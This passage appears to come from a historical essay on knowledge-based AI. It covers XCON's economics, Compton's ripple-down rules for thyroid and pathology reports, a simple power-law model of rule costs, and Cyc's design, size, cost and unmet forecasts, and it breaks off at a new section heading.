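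The program was worth this expense to Digital. It configured more than 97 percent of the VAX-11 orders received, and Bobrow and colleagues explain that customers paid only after their machines started working, so a missing part delayed payment. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives savings of $25 million a year and a total of 80,000 orders processed by 1986. It gives no basis for the $25 million, but one year's savings at that rate would equal $500,000 for each of the 50 person-years. The savings would probably have covered the labor even if the true figure was several times lower. Few expert systems handled enough cases to spread the cost of each rule so widely.

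Digital also had an advantage over the medical projects because a technician trying to build a machine was likely to discover an incorrect configuration. The plants' problem reports cost little compared with having eight specialists rate meningitis prescriptions, and they kept arriving. KubeDojo reports that former technical editors reviewed the program's output and acted as its mentors, so their expertise remained part of the process.

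XCON needed upkeep for two main reasons, which are hard to separate in these figures. Digital kept changing its products, and customers kept placing orders that no rule covered. The second cause is easier to study in laboratory reports on the thyroid, because thyroid biology does not change from year to year.

### Thyroid reports in Sydney

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that went into routine use in the mid-1980s, commented on thyroid test results for the Garvan Institute and St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. The laboratory measured a few hormones, and the program added a sentence or two to help the patient's doctor interpret the results.

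The experts accepted most of these comments from the beginning, but Paul Compton, who worked on the system, and his colleagues kept changing the rules for years to correct the few percent that were unacceptable. The rule base grew a great deal for a small gain in accuracy. They added conditions to stop rules from applying to the wrong patients, and some rules became long and hard to follow. Any change could also spoil comments that had been right, so the group kept the cases that had led to earlier changes and reran them each time, as MYCIN's builders did.

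This work led Compton to think that an expert who gives a reason is justifying a conclusion against some alternative, and that the reason is reliable only in that setting. An expert who says "because the hormone is high" means that the high level distinguishes this patient from another who might seem similar. Problems arise when a knowledge engineer writes the reason down as a general rule. Compton's solution, ripple-down rules, stores each reason together with the setting in which the expert gave it.

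### Ripple-down rules

Every rule has a condition, a conclusion and one stored case, the one that led the expert to write the rule. A rule may also have a list of exceptions, which are rules of the same kind. To classify a case, the program starts with a default conclusion and checks its exceptions in order. If an exception's condition holds, the program adopts that exception's conclusion and then checks the exceptions to it. When no further exception holds, the program returns the last conclusion it adopted.

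When the expert rejects an answer:

1. The program finds the rule that gave the answer, and that rule's stored case.
2. It lists the differences between the stored case and the new one.
3. The expert gives the correct conclusion and picks one or more of the differences as the reason.
4. The program adds this as a new rule at the end of the list of exceptions to the rule that was wrong, and stores the new case with it.

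This made-up example uses two measurements, T4 and TSH. The thyroid gland produces the hormone T4. TSH, a hormone from the pituitary gland, stimulates the thyroid and normally rises when T4 is too low. Thyroxine tablets replace missing T4. The default is to print no comment, and the case stored with it is a healthy patient.

| Case | TSH | T4 | Takes thyroxine | Program's comment | Pathologist's comment |
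|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | low | no | none | underactive thyroid |
| B | high | low | yes | underactive thyroid | thyroxine dose may be too low |
| C | high | normal | no | underactive thyroid | mild underactivity, repeat the test |

Case A differs from the healthy patient in both hormones, and the pathologist picks the high TSH as the condition of rule 1. Rule 1 gives the wrong comment for case B, so the program compares B with A. The only difference is the tablets, which become the condition of rule 2. Rule 1 also gives the wrong comment for case C, because this patient takes no tablets and rule 2 does not apply. C differs from A in having a normal T4, which becomes the condition of rule 3.

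```
default: no comment                           (healthy patient)
  1. except if TSH is high:
     underactive thyroid                      (case A)
       2. except if the patient takes thyroxine:
          thyroxine dose may be too low       (case B)
       3. except if T4 is normal:
          mild underactivity, repeat the test (case C)
```

The pathologist never has to decide where a rule belongs or read the other rules. Old cases don't have to be rerun either, because comparing the new case with one stored case is enough. A new exception can affect only cases that get their answer from the rule that was wrong. Only one stored case does, the one saved with that rule, and the new condition is false for it because the pathologist chose the condition from a list of differences between the two cases. Every stored case therefore keeps its correct answer, however large the rule base becomes.

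This guarantee does not cover cases that nobody stored. For example, a rare pituitary tumor makes TSH by itself and overstimulates the thyroid, so TSH and T4 are both high. Rule 1 applies to such a patient and rules 2 and 3 don't, so the program would print that the thyroid is underactive when it is actually overactive. If a pathologist notices, a fourth rule takes a minute to add, but otherwise the report goes out with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

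The method also leads to repetition. Suppose a patient takes thyroxine and has a high TSH but a normal T4. Rule 2 supplies the comment, and the program never reaches rule 3. A pathologist who suspects that this patient often forgets the tablets would add an exception to rule 2, again with a normal T4 as its condition. Similar knowledge can end up in many places, in an order that depends on which patients came in first. Although the rules are easy to write, someone who wants to know everything they imply about a normal T4 has to search the whole structure.

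People seem to find rules with exceptions a natural way to write down what they know. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, mentions a 1991 experiment in which Kremer encoded an oil company's procedure manual and found rules with exceptions the most natural form for it. But a manual is already in writing, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge that an expert has never had to put into words.

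### PEIRS and later laboratories

The main test of ripple-down rules in practice was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in the early 1990s. A pathologist maintained it without a knowledge engineer and added rules while the program was in daily use. Compton and his colleagues reported that adding a rule took a few minutes, and that this did not rise noticeably as the rule base grew. At three minutes each, 2,000 rules would take 100 hours. PUFF's 55 rules had taken up to 50 hours of an expert's time, as well as weeks of work by engineers.

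Other pathology laboratories later used commercial systems based on the method. In 2011 Compton and colleagues, some of them from the company that sold these systems, described their long-term use. Laboratory staff had kept adding rules for years, and each rule still took only minutes to add.

This is the strongest evidence from the period that the knowledge acquisition bottleneck can be eased. Pathologists used ripple-down rules as part of their work, whereas MYCIN's specialists never used TEIRESIAS routinely. However, the evidence comes from the method's developers, and the conditions were favorable. The inputs were mostly numbers from instruments, and each answer was a comment that a pathologist could judge at a glance. In R1, by contrast, the steps of a configuration depended on one another, and an expert who saw a bad diagram would first have had to find which of a thousand steps had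 caused it.

### A cost curve for rare cases

A simple model shows why the last few errors take so many rules. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to these systems. Rank the types of case from commonest to rarest, and suppose that the i-th type has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), where α is greater than 1. A larger α means that rare types make up less of the total. Suppose also that each rule covers one type and that the builders cover the commonest types first. After n rules, the share of cases left uncovered is roughly

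U(n) ∝ n^(−α) summed over all later types ≈ n^(1−α) / (α − 1)

Cutting the uncovered share to a tenth of its size takes 10^(1/(α−1)) times as many rules, which is 10 times as many if α is 2 and 100 times as many if α is 1.5.

This is a power law, and exponential growth would be far worse. Suppose that the number of rules instead doubled whenever the average number of cases between errors rose by ten. Starting every column at 100 rules for an error rate of 10 percent gives this:

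| Errors | Cases per error | Rules, α = 2 | Rules, α = 1.5 | Rules, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 51,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 6 × 10^31 |

A large organization could write 10,000 rules, and Digital wrote more than half that many, but nobody could write 10^31. The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse because, even under the power law, each extra nine of accuracy (from 90 percent to 99 to 99.9) multiplies the number of rules by a constant factor. But as the error rate itself falls, the number of rules grows much more slowly under the power law.

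XCON allows a rough comparison. About 24 percent of orders in 1980 had a fault that came from the program's knowledge, and by 1986 it was failing to configure at most 3 percent of VAX-11 orders, so errors had fallen about eightfold. Meanwhile the builders added 2,500 rules to the original 750, multiplying the total by 4.3, or by about 2.7 if we count only the additions that refined existing knowledge. These figures correspond to values of α between 2.4 and 3.1, at which a tenfold cut in errors would take three to five times as many rules. But the two error rates measure different things, and some value of α will fit any two points, so the comparison shows only that the published numbers don't require exponential growth.

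The model also implies that ripple-down rules do not remove the work of finding mistakes, which grows as mistakes become rarer. A pathologist reads about ten reports to find a mistake when one in ten is wrong, but about a thousand when one in a thousand is wrong. The total reading needed to find n rules grows roughly as n^α, so if α is 2, ten times as many rules require a hundred times as much reading. At three minutes a rule, writing the rules soon takes less time than the reading, and the pathologist has to stay alert through long runs of correct reports.

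Covering rare cases also makes it more work to keep up with a changing field, since each added rule may later need revision. If half the rules change every year, a system ten times larger needs ten times as many revisions each year it is in use. Digital could pay for this because it sold a limited list of products in large numbers, and the thyroid laboratory had a stable subject with few measurements. Cyc took on common sense, which has no such limits, and its rule base grew far larger than XCON's.

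## Cyc: the plan to write down common sense, and how the system works, 1984–1995

Before he began Cyc, Douglas Lenat tried twice to build programs that would discover new knowledge on their own. The first was AM, his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford. It started with just over a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which were interesting. For example, AM derived the concept of divisors by running multiplication backward. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

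Then AM slowed down. Its rules suited sets but were little help with numbers, so the new concepts became less and less interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also alter its own rules. EURISKO designed fleets that won a national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981 and again in 1982, though Lenat sorted through its results along the way. It also stopped finding new things once it had exhausted what its starting rules made possible. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced part of AM's success to its programming language. AM's concepts were short Lisp functions, and a small change to a short Lisp function often produces another that means something in mathematics, though this is true of few other subjects.

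Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalls that this work left him pessimistic about machine learning, because a program can learn only things close to what it already has. He thought programs that read English faced the same difficulty. If police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see this, and Lenat did not believe that statistics about words could replace that knowledge. No program could handle such sentences in 1984, but language models have since learned to do so from text alone, which makes this argument for writing the knowledge by hand much weaker.

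Lenat's other reason was that expert systems failed absurdly outside their fields. In one of his stock examples, a program for skin diseases takes a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about Cyc, attributes this brittleness mainly to a lack of general knowledge, such as the facts that wet metal may rust and that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

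John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a similar complaint about MYCIN in 1984. In the online version of his paper, McCarthy (1996) describes entering a case in which a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera causes severe fluid loss and the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know this and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhea. MYCIN's builders had never written rules for intestinal infections, so the example isn't evidence against its advice on meningitis. But the printed advice would not warn a user that the case was outside the program's field.

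### The 1985 plan

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The name comes from "encyclopedia". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) published the plan in *CYC*. They argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge or by drawing analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. A program would need a large store of general and specific knowledge to do the same.

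Cyc's developers planned to start with about 400 articles, or 1,000 paragraphs, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Lions and tigers would count as one type of article, but cheese and cheesemaking as two. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would then add the other 99 percent, about 30,000 articles, mostly by copying. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed.

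The first article they tried was about coke, the fuel. Its three sentences describe a hard, gray, porous substance left after heating bituminous coal without air and used in blast furnaces to extract metal from ore. They worked through it roughly as follows.

1. They entered the stated facts in a frame, which is a record with named slots such as color and hardness. This immediately raised the question of what coke is hard compared with. It is hard for a solid fuel but not beside steel, so the entry had to include the comparison.
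2. They moved each fact to the most general entry for which it was true. Most of the description of smelting, for example, ended up under processes in general.
3. They wrote down what the article's author had assumed. Half a piece of coke is still coke. People class things as fuels because of what they do and not how they look. An industrial process has to yield something worth more than what goes into it.
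4. They looked for unstated facts that connect one sentence to the next, and found almost none in an article this short.
5. They collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer. A wrong answer from Cyc meant that it lacked either a fact or a method of reasoning.

Each assumed fact could rest on further assumed facts, in an endless chain. Lenat and colleagues reported that in practice the chain ended quite soon, at basic facts about physics, economics and human motivation. Clancey had noticed something similar about explanations.

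Entering 30,000 articles was estimated to take about 150 person-years, since most were one paragraph long and a person could conservatively enter one paragraph a day. The estimate assumed that new common-sense concepts would soon become rare, but in the fall of 1985 an average article still required dozens of them. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at one new concept for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would require 3,000 new concepts, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article. They said that if the rate did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense. They also said that if they could not represent one example of each type of article within a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project.

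Hand-coding was supposed to be temporary. Lenat expected that in the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to understand ordinary text and would begin reading the remaining articles and other sources for itself.

### How common sense could repair a rule

To show what an expert system would gain, Lenat and colleagues used a medical rule that looks harmless:

```
IF    a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?", and
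      the answer is yes
THEN  the patient has X
```

This rule makes sense to a person who already knows about doctors, patients and interviews. An ordinary expert system has only the symbols, and the rule could just as well be "if F083(A, B, C) is D, conclude F002(B, C)". Its builders would find the exceptions one wrong diagnosis at a time, as R1's builders did with its orders.

With Cyc, the expert would first have to connect each term to an existing entry. Asking in an interview is a kind of querying, and querying is a kind of two-way communication that also involves remembering. The entries for communicating and remembering include constraints: the listener must understand the speaker, the speaker must want to get the message across, and the memory must be accurate. Cyc could collect these constraints and negate each one, which produces a list of ways the rule might fail:

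- the patient did not understand the question
- the doctor did not want to ask the true question
- the doctor misunderstood the answer
- the patient did not want to give the true answer
- the patient remembered wrongly
- the doctor remembered the answer wrongly

General knowledge could also remove items from the list. Doctors provide a service to patients, so the second exception is unlikely.

Someone writing the medical rule would not have had to think of patients who lie. This is the plan's most attractive feature, because one entry about communication would also supply exceptions to rules in law, banking and teaching. But the list only shows where the rule can fail. To decide whether a particular patient is lying, a program would need to know which facts people hide and why. The example also used only a handful of entries, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show that it would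 work in a knowledge base of useful size.

### From the articles to what they leave out

Over the next ten years the project's emphasis moved from the contents of encyclopedia articles to the knowledge that their writers take for granted. Lenat gave several examples in 1995. Nobody eats while asleep. Other people's noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not. People remember the past and not the future. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in two gives two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in two does not give two tables. Lenat argued that no encyclopedia, textbook or database contains such statements, because printing them would confuse or insult the reader.

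The coke article had already pointed toward this change, since most of what it assumed concerned fuels, energy and economics in general. But the change left the project without a clear end point. The 1985 plan had one because an encyclopedia has a known number of articles, whereas nobody has a list of everything that writers leave out.

It also changed elicitation. MYCIN's engineers had questioned specialists, while Cyc's writers mostly questioned themselves, and Lenat and colleagues thought introspection was adequate if they worked one sentence at a time. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments count less against this method than against expert systems, because Cyc's writers were reporting what they believed about the world, not how they made a judgment. A colleague can check the statement that nobody is in two places at once without asking how its author thought of it. Introspection is less reliable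 for finding what is missing. R1's experts had wrongly insisted that their accounts of two subtasks were complete, and their subject was much smaller.

### Terms, predicates and defaults

Cyc's first language consisted of frames and slots, and ordinary English was hard to express in it. Lenat and colleagues listed six meanings for the encyclopedia's remark that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. For example, the wings might be small in absolute terms, small compared with other parts of a grebe, or, as the writer had meant, smaller in proportion to the body than those of other aquatic birds. The researchers made a separate kind of slot for each meaning. Some statements hardly fitted into slots, including "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and statements about what one country believes another country wants.

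The project therefore moved to a language based on predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects and relations, with some extensions. This language is CycL. Its terms name individuals, such as France, or collections, such as all trees. A predicate joins terms into a statement and comes first inside the parentheses. In slightly simplified form:

```
(isa France Country)
(between Austin Dallas SanAntonio)
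(implies (isa ?x Surgeon) (isa ?x Doctor))
```

The third line is a rule in which `?x` stands for anything. CycL also has functions that build new terms from old ones, so a writer can refer to LiquidForm(nitrogen) without first creating a term for liquid nitrogen. Each statement in the knowledge base, whether fact or rule, is called an assertion. By 1995, after about a person-century of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 basic terms and a million assertions entered by hand.

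Cyc assumes that nearly all its assertions are true unless something counts against them. At first each assertion had a numerical certainty factor, like the rules in MYCIN. Lenat explains that the project dropped these because writers had to invent precise numbers. They know it is very likely that you can see someone's nose but not their heart, but if they enter 0.99982, they have made up most of the digits. Because any two numbers can be compared, writers also begin to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people do it to hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's writers instead state, where necessary, that one assertion is less likely than another, and the program compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. MYCIN's experts had also preferred such comparisons to numbers.

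CycL treats events as objects. A writer could record Napoleon's death with a predicate that links the person to the year, but would need a new predicate to add the place and another to add the cause. If the death is an object with its own name, anyone can add facts about it later, and other assertions can refer to it.

### Microtheories

At first the writers tried to make every assertion true in every context and put them all in one pool. This was hard even for the assertion about noses, which depends on people being awake, sighted and reasonably healthy, and on there being enough light. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may well see a heart, and in total darkness nobody sees anything.

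Cyc puts each assertion into one or more microtheories, or contexts. Each microtheory has its own assumptions, and its assertions must be consistent with each other but need not agree with those in other microtheories. In standard logic a single contradiction implies every statement. In a single shared pool, one careless entry that contradicted another could therefore in principle support any conclusion. Separate microtheories let Cyc store a child's ideas about physics, or a story with vampires, alongside an adult's understanding of the world.

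Cyc can use an assertion from one microtheory in another, but it has to add any assumption that the second does not share. In a microtheory that makes no assumption about light, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses". Lenat compares the result to a suit of armor, whose plates are small and rigid but meet at joints. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of microtheories, many about particular situations such as weddings, camping trips, office life and driving.

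Microtheories also let the project avoid some very old problems. The writers entered several partial theories of time or causation, each of which handled some common cases, instead of looking for one correct theory. The program or its user then has to pick a suitable microtheory, and that choice may itself require common sense.

### Napoleon and Wellington

Consider two sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Lenat and colleagues worked on a close variant in 1985, after McCarthy drew their attention to it. A reader has no trouble seeing that Wellington was sad because he heard that Napoleon had died, though neither sentence mentions his hearing of it. A CycL version, with predicate names simplified for reading, might be this:

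```
First sentence
  (isa Death1 Dying)
  (personWhoDies Death1 Napoleon)
  (year Death1 1821)

Second sentence
  (isa Sadness1 FeelingSad)
  (personWhoFeels Sadness1 Wellington)
  (strength Sadness1 High)

Implied by the two together
  (isa Hearing1 HearingNews)
  (personWhoHears Hearing1 Wellington)
  (newsHeard Hearing1 Death1)
  (before Death1 Hearing1)
  (causes Hearing1 Sadness1)
```

The last five lines need support from elsewhere in the knowledge base. Most of these background assertions come from the 1985 analysis.

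| Background assertion | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have an interest in it | Wellington knew of the death and cared about it |
| To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear of it | Wellington was alive at some time after the death |
| A person lives for one continuous interval | Wellington outlived Napoleon |
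| Nobody can be in two places at once; Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was in Europe | Wellington did not witness the death, so he heard of it |
| News of what happens to famous people spreads widely, and deaths are among such news | Many people would pass this on |
| European countries had been in regular communication for centuries | The news could reach Wellington |
| Such news is especially likely to reach important contemporaries and people close to the famous person, including enemies | Wellington would be among the first to hear |
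| Napoleon and Wellington were contemporaries and bitter enemies | The previous assertion applies to them |

Lenat and colleagues pointed out that if Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear of it, so the assertions about fame are necessary. They then asked why people pass on news at all, and traced it to listeners' curiosity and speakers' self-importance. To place these two motives, they drew up a tree of human goals with survival and emotional well-being near the top. Cyc would ordinarily use the shallow rule that famous people hear about each other, and would reason from motives only when that rule failed.

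The background assertions explain why Wellington would hear the news and care about it, but an enemy's death might just as easily please him. To explain his sadness, Cyc would need another assertion, perhaps that rival generals can respect each other, and nobody would notice it was missing until they asked why he was sad.

McCarthy thought the reasoning ought to be short. His note *Napoleon and Wellington hearing of each others deaths* (1989) starts with the opposite question, whether Napoleon could have heard of Wellington's death. It uses two axioms:

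time(p hears of e) > time(e)

time(e) < time(death of whoever performs e)

Hearing is an event that the hearer performs. Napoleon would have had to hear of Wellington's death after Wellington died in 1852 and before his own death in 1821, which is impossible.

The axioms in this first version cover every event that someone can describe, including events that never took place, so the phrase "Napoleon's hearing of Wellington's death" is enough to make them contradict history. McCarthy fixed this by restricting the second axiom to events that actually occur. The impossibility then proves, correctly, that Napoleon did not hear of Wellington's death. To show that Wellington heard of Napoleon's death, McCarthy needed only three statements: Napoleon was very important, the death of a very important person is big news, and active people hear big news.

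McCarthy reported a concern about proofs like this from R. V. Guha, who worked with Lenat on Cyc, and thought it valid. If someone describes a real event but gets one detail wrong, Cyc might infer that no such event occurred and lose all the correct conclusions along with the false one. McCarthy suggested that opening a separate context for the details might contain the contradiction. His three statements are far easier to check than the longer analysis, but they depend on the undefined word "active", which must exclude anyone at sea, in prison or gravely ill.

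### One rule for a hundred million statements

One general rule can replace a great many specific ones. Lenat gave the example of the occupations in Cyc, which numbered about a thousand. Its writers entered about a thousand rules of the form "surgeons are doctors", and one general rule that two occupations are more or less independent unless one is a special case of the other. Without the general rule, they would have needed another million rules, such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

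The saving grows with the square of the number of categories. Take 10,000 kinds of animal. They form about 10^8 ordered pairs, or 5 × 10^7 if "no mouse is a moose" and "no moose is a mouse" count as the same statement. One rule replaces nearly all of them:

```
IF    A and B are both groups in the biological classification, and
      A is not known to be a kind of B, and
      B is not known to be a kind of A
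THEN  by default, nothing is both an A and a B
```

The writers still have to enter only each animal's place in the classification, which takes roughly one assertion per animal. Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring because a knowledge base that stored all the pairs would be thousands of times larger without containing any more knowledge.

The rule makes omissions more harmful because it depends on what is absent from the knowledge base. If a writer enters the red deer and forgets to add that it is a kind of deer, Cyc will conclude that no red deer is a deer. Without the rule, it would only fail to answer the question.

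### What people write and what the machine uses

A general-purpose theorem prover would be far too slow with a million assertions because it would have to try too many combinations. Lenat and Guha therefore divided Cyc into two levels. At the epistemological level, people write assertions in CycL without having to consider how the program will use them. At the heuristic level, the program stores the same knowledge in whatever form lets it answer a given kind of question quickly.

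For example, one CycL rule can state that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. A theorem prover might apply this rule repeatedly to irrelevant triples. A special-purpose reasoner instead stores the classification as a network of links and follows them upward, from "mouse" through "rodent" to "mammal", and from "moose" through "deer" to "mammal". Neither animal is on the other's path, so the reasoner can apply the rule from the last section after perhaps a dozen steps.

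*Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems* (Lenat and Guha, 1990) describes dozens of these reasoning modules. Cyc kept its assertions separate from the modules, whereas early DENDRAL had carbon's atomic weight written into a program function. Cyc's programmers could therefore replace a module without rewriting any assertions, and the assertions remained readable.

Lenat says the project gave up completeness, the guarantee that a reasoner will eventually derive everything that follows from its assertions, in exchange for an expressive language and reasonable speed. So when Cyc finds no answer, either the knowledge is missing or the program stopped looking too soon. Finding out which requires searching the knowledge base, and this ambiguity makes it harder to estimate Cyc's coverage by asking it questions.

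### Objections before 1995

Drew McDermott had been a leading advocate of writing common sense in logic, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) he argued against the idea that researchers could write down what people know first and work out later how a program should use it. That order makes sense if most everyday reasoning is roughly deduction, because the axioms then determine what follows. McDermott thought little of it is. Someone who sees a wet street and infers that it has rained is choosing a good explanation, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. He argued that without a program that uses the axioms, researchers can't tell whether they have written the right ones. McDermott also reviewed Lenat and Guha's book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which in 1993 printed several reviews and a reply from Guha and Lenat.

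Cyc's design meets the first part of this argument better than the second. Lenat wrote that Cyc reasons by weighing arguments, which leaves room for a conclusion that is only the best explanation available, and that he chose formal methods for practical reasons, not for their elegance. For testing, the 1985 procedure attached questions to each article, but the people who wrote the questions had just written the answers, so they were unlikely to ask about anything they had not thought of. The 1979 test of R1 had a similar weakness.

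Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticized the project's assumptions more broadly. His paper *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) responded to *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, in which Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that intelligence depends mainly on having a great deal of knowledge, both general and specific. Smith thought they had gone straight from broad intuitions to a detailed design without the theory needed to connect them. He also argued that the meaning of a statement depends on who uses it, when and for what; that much of what people know is not in the form of statements; and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world its symbols are about.

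Microtheories partly address the point about context. Lenat mentions very short-lived ones, such as a single moment in a conversation, in which "now" and "it" have definite meanings. Once such a context exists, Cyc can reason correctly within it, but something still has to determine what the word "it" refers to.

The 1985 plan excluded perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like, so Cyc did not try to capture all knowledge that is not in statements. Polanyi's witness who could pick out a face would have had nothing to enter into the system.

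Smith's demand that the system take part in the world has less force if Cyc is a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat says he aims to amplify people's minds, as engines amplify their muscles, and is not trying to understand human cognition. A person who uses Cyc as a tool can supply the link between a term and the thing it names, as the driver in the car example had to decide whether the lights had come on. That arrangement does not suit the plan's later stage, when Cyc would learn by reading, with much less human help, and would have to match words to its own terms.

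Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Shepherd had started Cyc with little chance of success and had seen no alternative. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how far users would get with something simpler.

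## What Cyc cost and what tests of it showed, 1994–2026

At the start of 1995 the Cyc group left MCC and became a company, Cycorp, which Lenat ran until he died in 2023. Its employees owned the stock, it took on no debt, and it published little about how well its system worked. Yuxi Liu, a computer scientist, collected the scattered figures on Cyc's size, cost and customers in a long critical essay in 2025. Liu concluded that Lenat's forty-year project had failed, a verdict quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025).

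### Thirty million assertions

| Date | Assertions | Person-years so far | Cost so far | Average labor per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | not published | 12 minutes |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million | 48 minutes |
| 2022–2023 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | 8 minutes |

The last column takes a person-year as 2,000 hours. Lenat gave the figures for 1995. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives the money and labor in the second row. Lenat's 2022 retrospective is titled *Creating a 30-Million-Rule System*. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shortly before Lenat died, gives the 2,000 person-years. The $200 million is Liu's total. Both dollar figures come to exactly $100,000 per person-year, so someone may have calculated them from the person-years.

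The 1985 plan allowed about 150 person-years for entering an encyclopedia by hand. The project used 13 times as much, and Cyc never reached the stage of reading on its own.

The counts of assertions are hard to compare. According to the 2001 mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Cycorp's staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size shortly before an outside visit in 1994 by removing redundant assertions. Also according to the post, the 1.4 million assertions of 2001 were three times the number at that visit. That would put the 1994 total below half a million, yet Lenat published a figure of a million the next year. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the staff added another half million in between or counted differently.

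In his retrospective, Lenat also estimates that drawing out the knowledge for a single rule, writing the rule and debugging it took about 80 minutes. At that rate, 2,000 person-years, or 4 million hours, is enough for 3 million rules, and 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years. But Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc has tens of millions of hand-written assertions, almost all of them general rules of thumb, and that someone checked each one for correctness, generality and placement before adding it. They put the whole effort at a few million hours, which agrees with the 2,000 person-years and leaves about 8 minutes for each of 30 million assertions.

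Most of the 30 million must therefore be something quicker to write than the rules Lenat had in mind. There are several candidates:

- **Classification.** OpenCyc, a free subset of the knowledge base, had 239,000 terms and about 2.1 million assertions in 2012, mainly statements of what kind of thing something is. That is nearly nine per term. The full system had 1.5 million terms by 2017, so the same density would give about 13 million assertions, more than half of its total at the time.
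- **Vocabulary.** Cyc's English dictionary covers about 200,000 words and phrases, and each needs statements about its spelling, part of speech and meanings.
- **Facts for customers.** On one project, analysts with a little training entered up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms.

If the staff wrote some assertions in 80 minutes each and the rest at 100 an hour, four million hours would be enough for about 2.8 million slow assertions and 27 million fast ones. But the staff also wrote software and worked on contracts. Lenat told an interviewer in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go. If only half the hours went into the knowledge base, the number of slow assertions falls to about 1.3 million. Better tools may also have reduced the 80 minutes over time, which would raise both estimates.

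A million or two general rules is still hundreds of times more than XCON had. But Lenat had called the number of assertions a red herring, and an outsider can learn very little from the figure of 30 million about how much common sense Cyc contains.

### Lenat's dates for learning by reading

Lenat originally planned for Cyc to start learning from ordinary text in the mid-1990s. He kept making forecasts, several of them numerical.

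| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Cyc would reach about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and from then on would gain knowledge more easily by reading than from its staff | It had 1 million in 1995 and 15 million by 2015, and the staff were still adding knowledge by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc would start learning by reading and discovery within ten years | It had not by 2005 |
| 2001 | The public would add 10 million assertions in 2002. Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person, and all that humanity knows by 2011 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
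| 2015 | The knowledge that Cyc needed to learn for itself was 95 percent complete | In 2023 people still checked every new assertion |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as a reason for selling it more widely. He thought most of the knowledge left to add belonged to particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine.

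Cyc could translate some English into CycL. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that its grammar module could handle about 75 percent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*, and that when Cyc had all the proper names, it translated most of those sentences as well as its staff did. The 2006 paper *Common Sense Reasoning* describes a system that found sentences, translated them and checked them against the knowledge base. Human reviewers judged about half of its results correct. Both figures come from Cyc's developers and measure different things, so they don't show that Cyc got worse. But if about half the results are wrong, someone has to check all of them, so automatic translation saves typing but leaves most of the harder work of deciding whether a statement is true in general and where it belongs in the knowledge base.

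The forecasts made the idea behind Cyc testable. Lenat had predicted that after about 10 million facts, reading would become the easier way to add knowledge. The knowledge base grew to three times that size, and reading did not take over. The threshold may have been too low, and the 100 million in the 2001 forecast suggests that Lenat had come to think so himself. Or the obstacle may have been translating ordinary sentences into logic, however many facts Cyc had. Lenat and Marcus concede that the chatbots of 2023 handled English better than Cyc did. Those chatbots had no hand-written knowledge base, so reading doesn't require knowledge to be written down in logic first.

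### Pratt's visit

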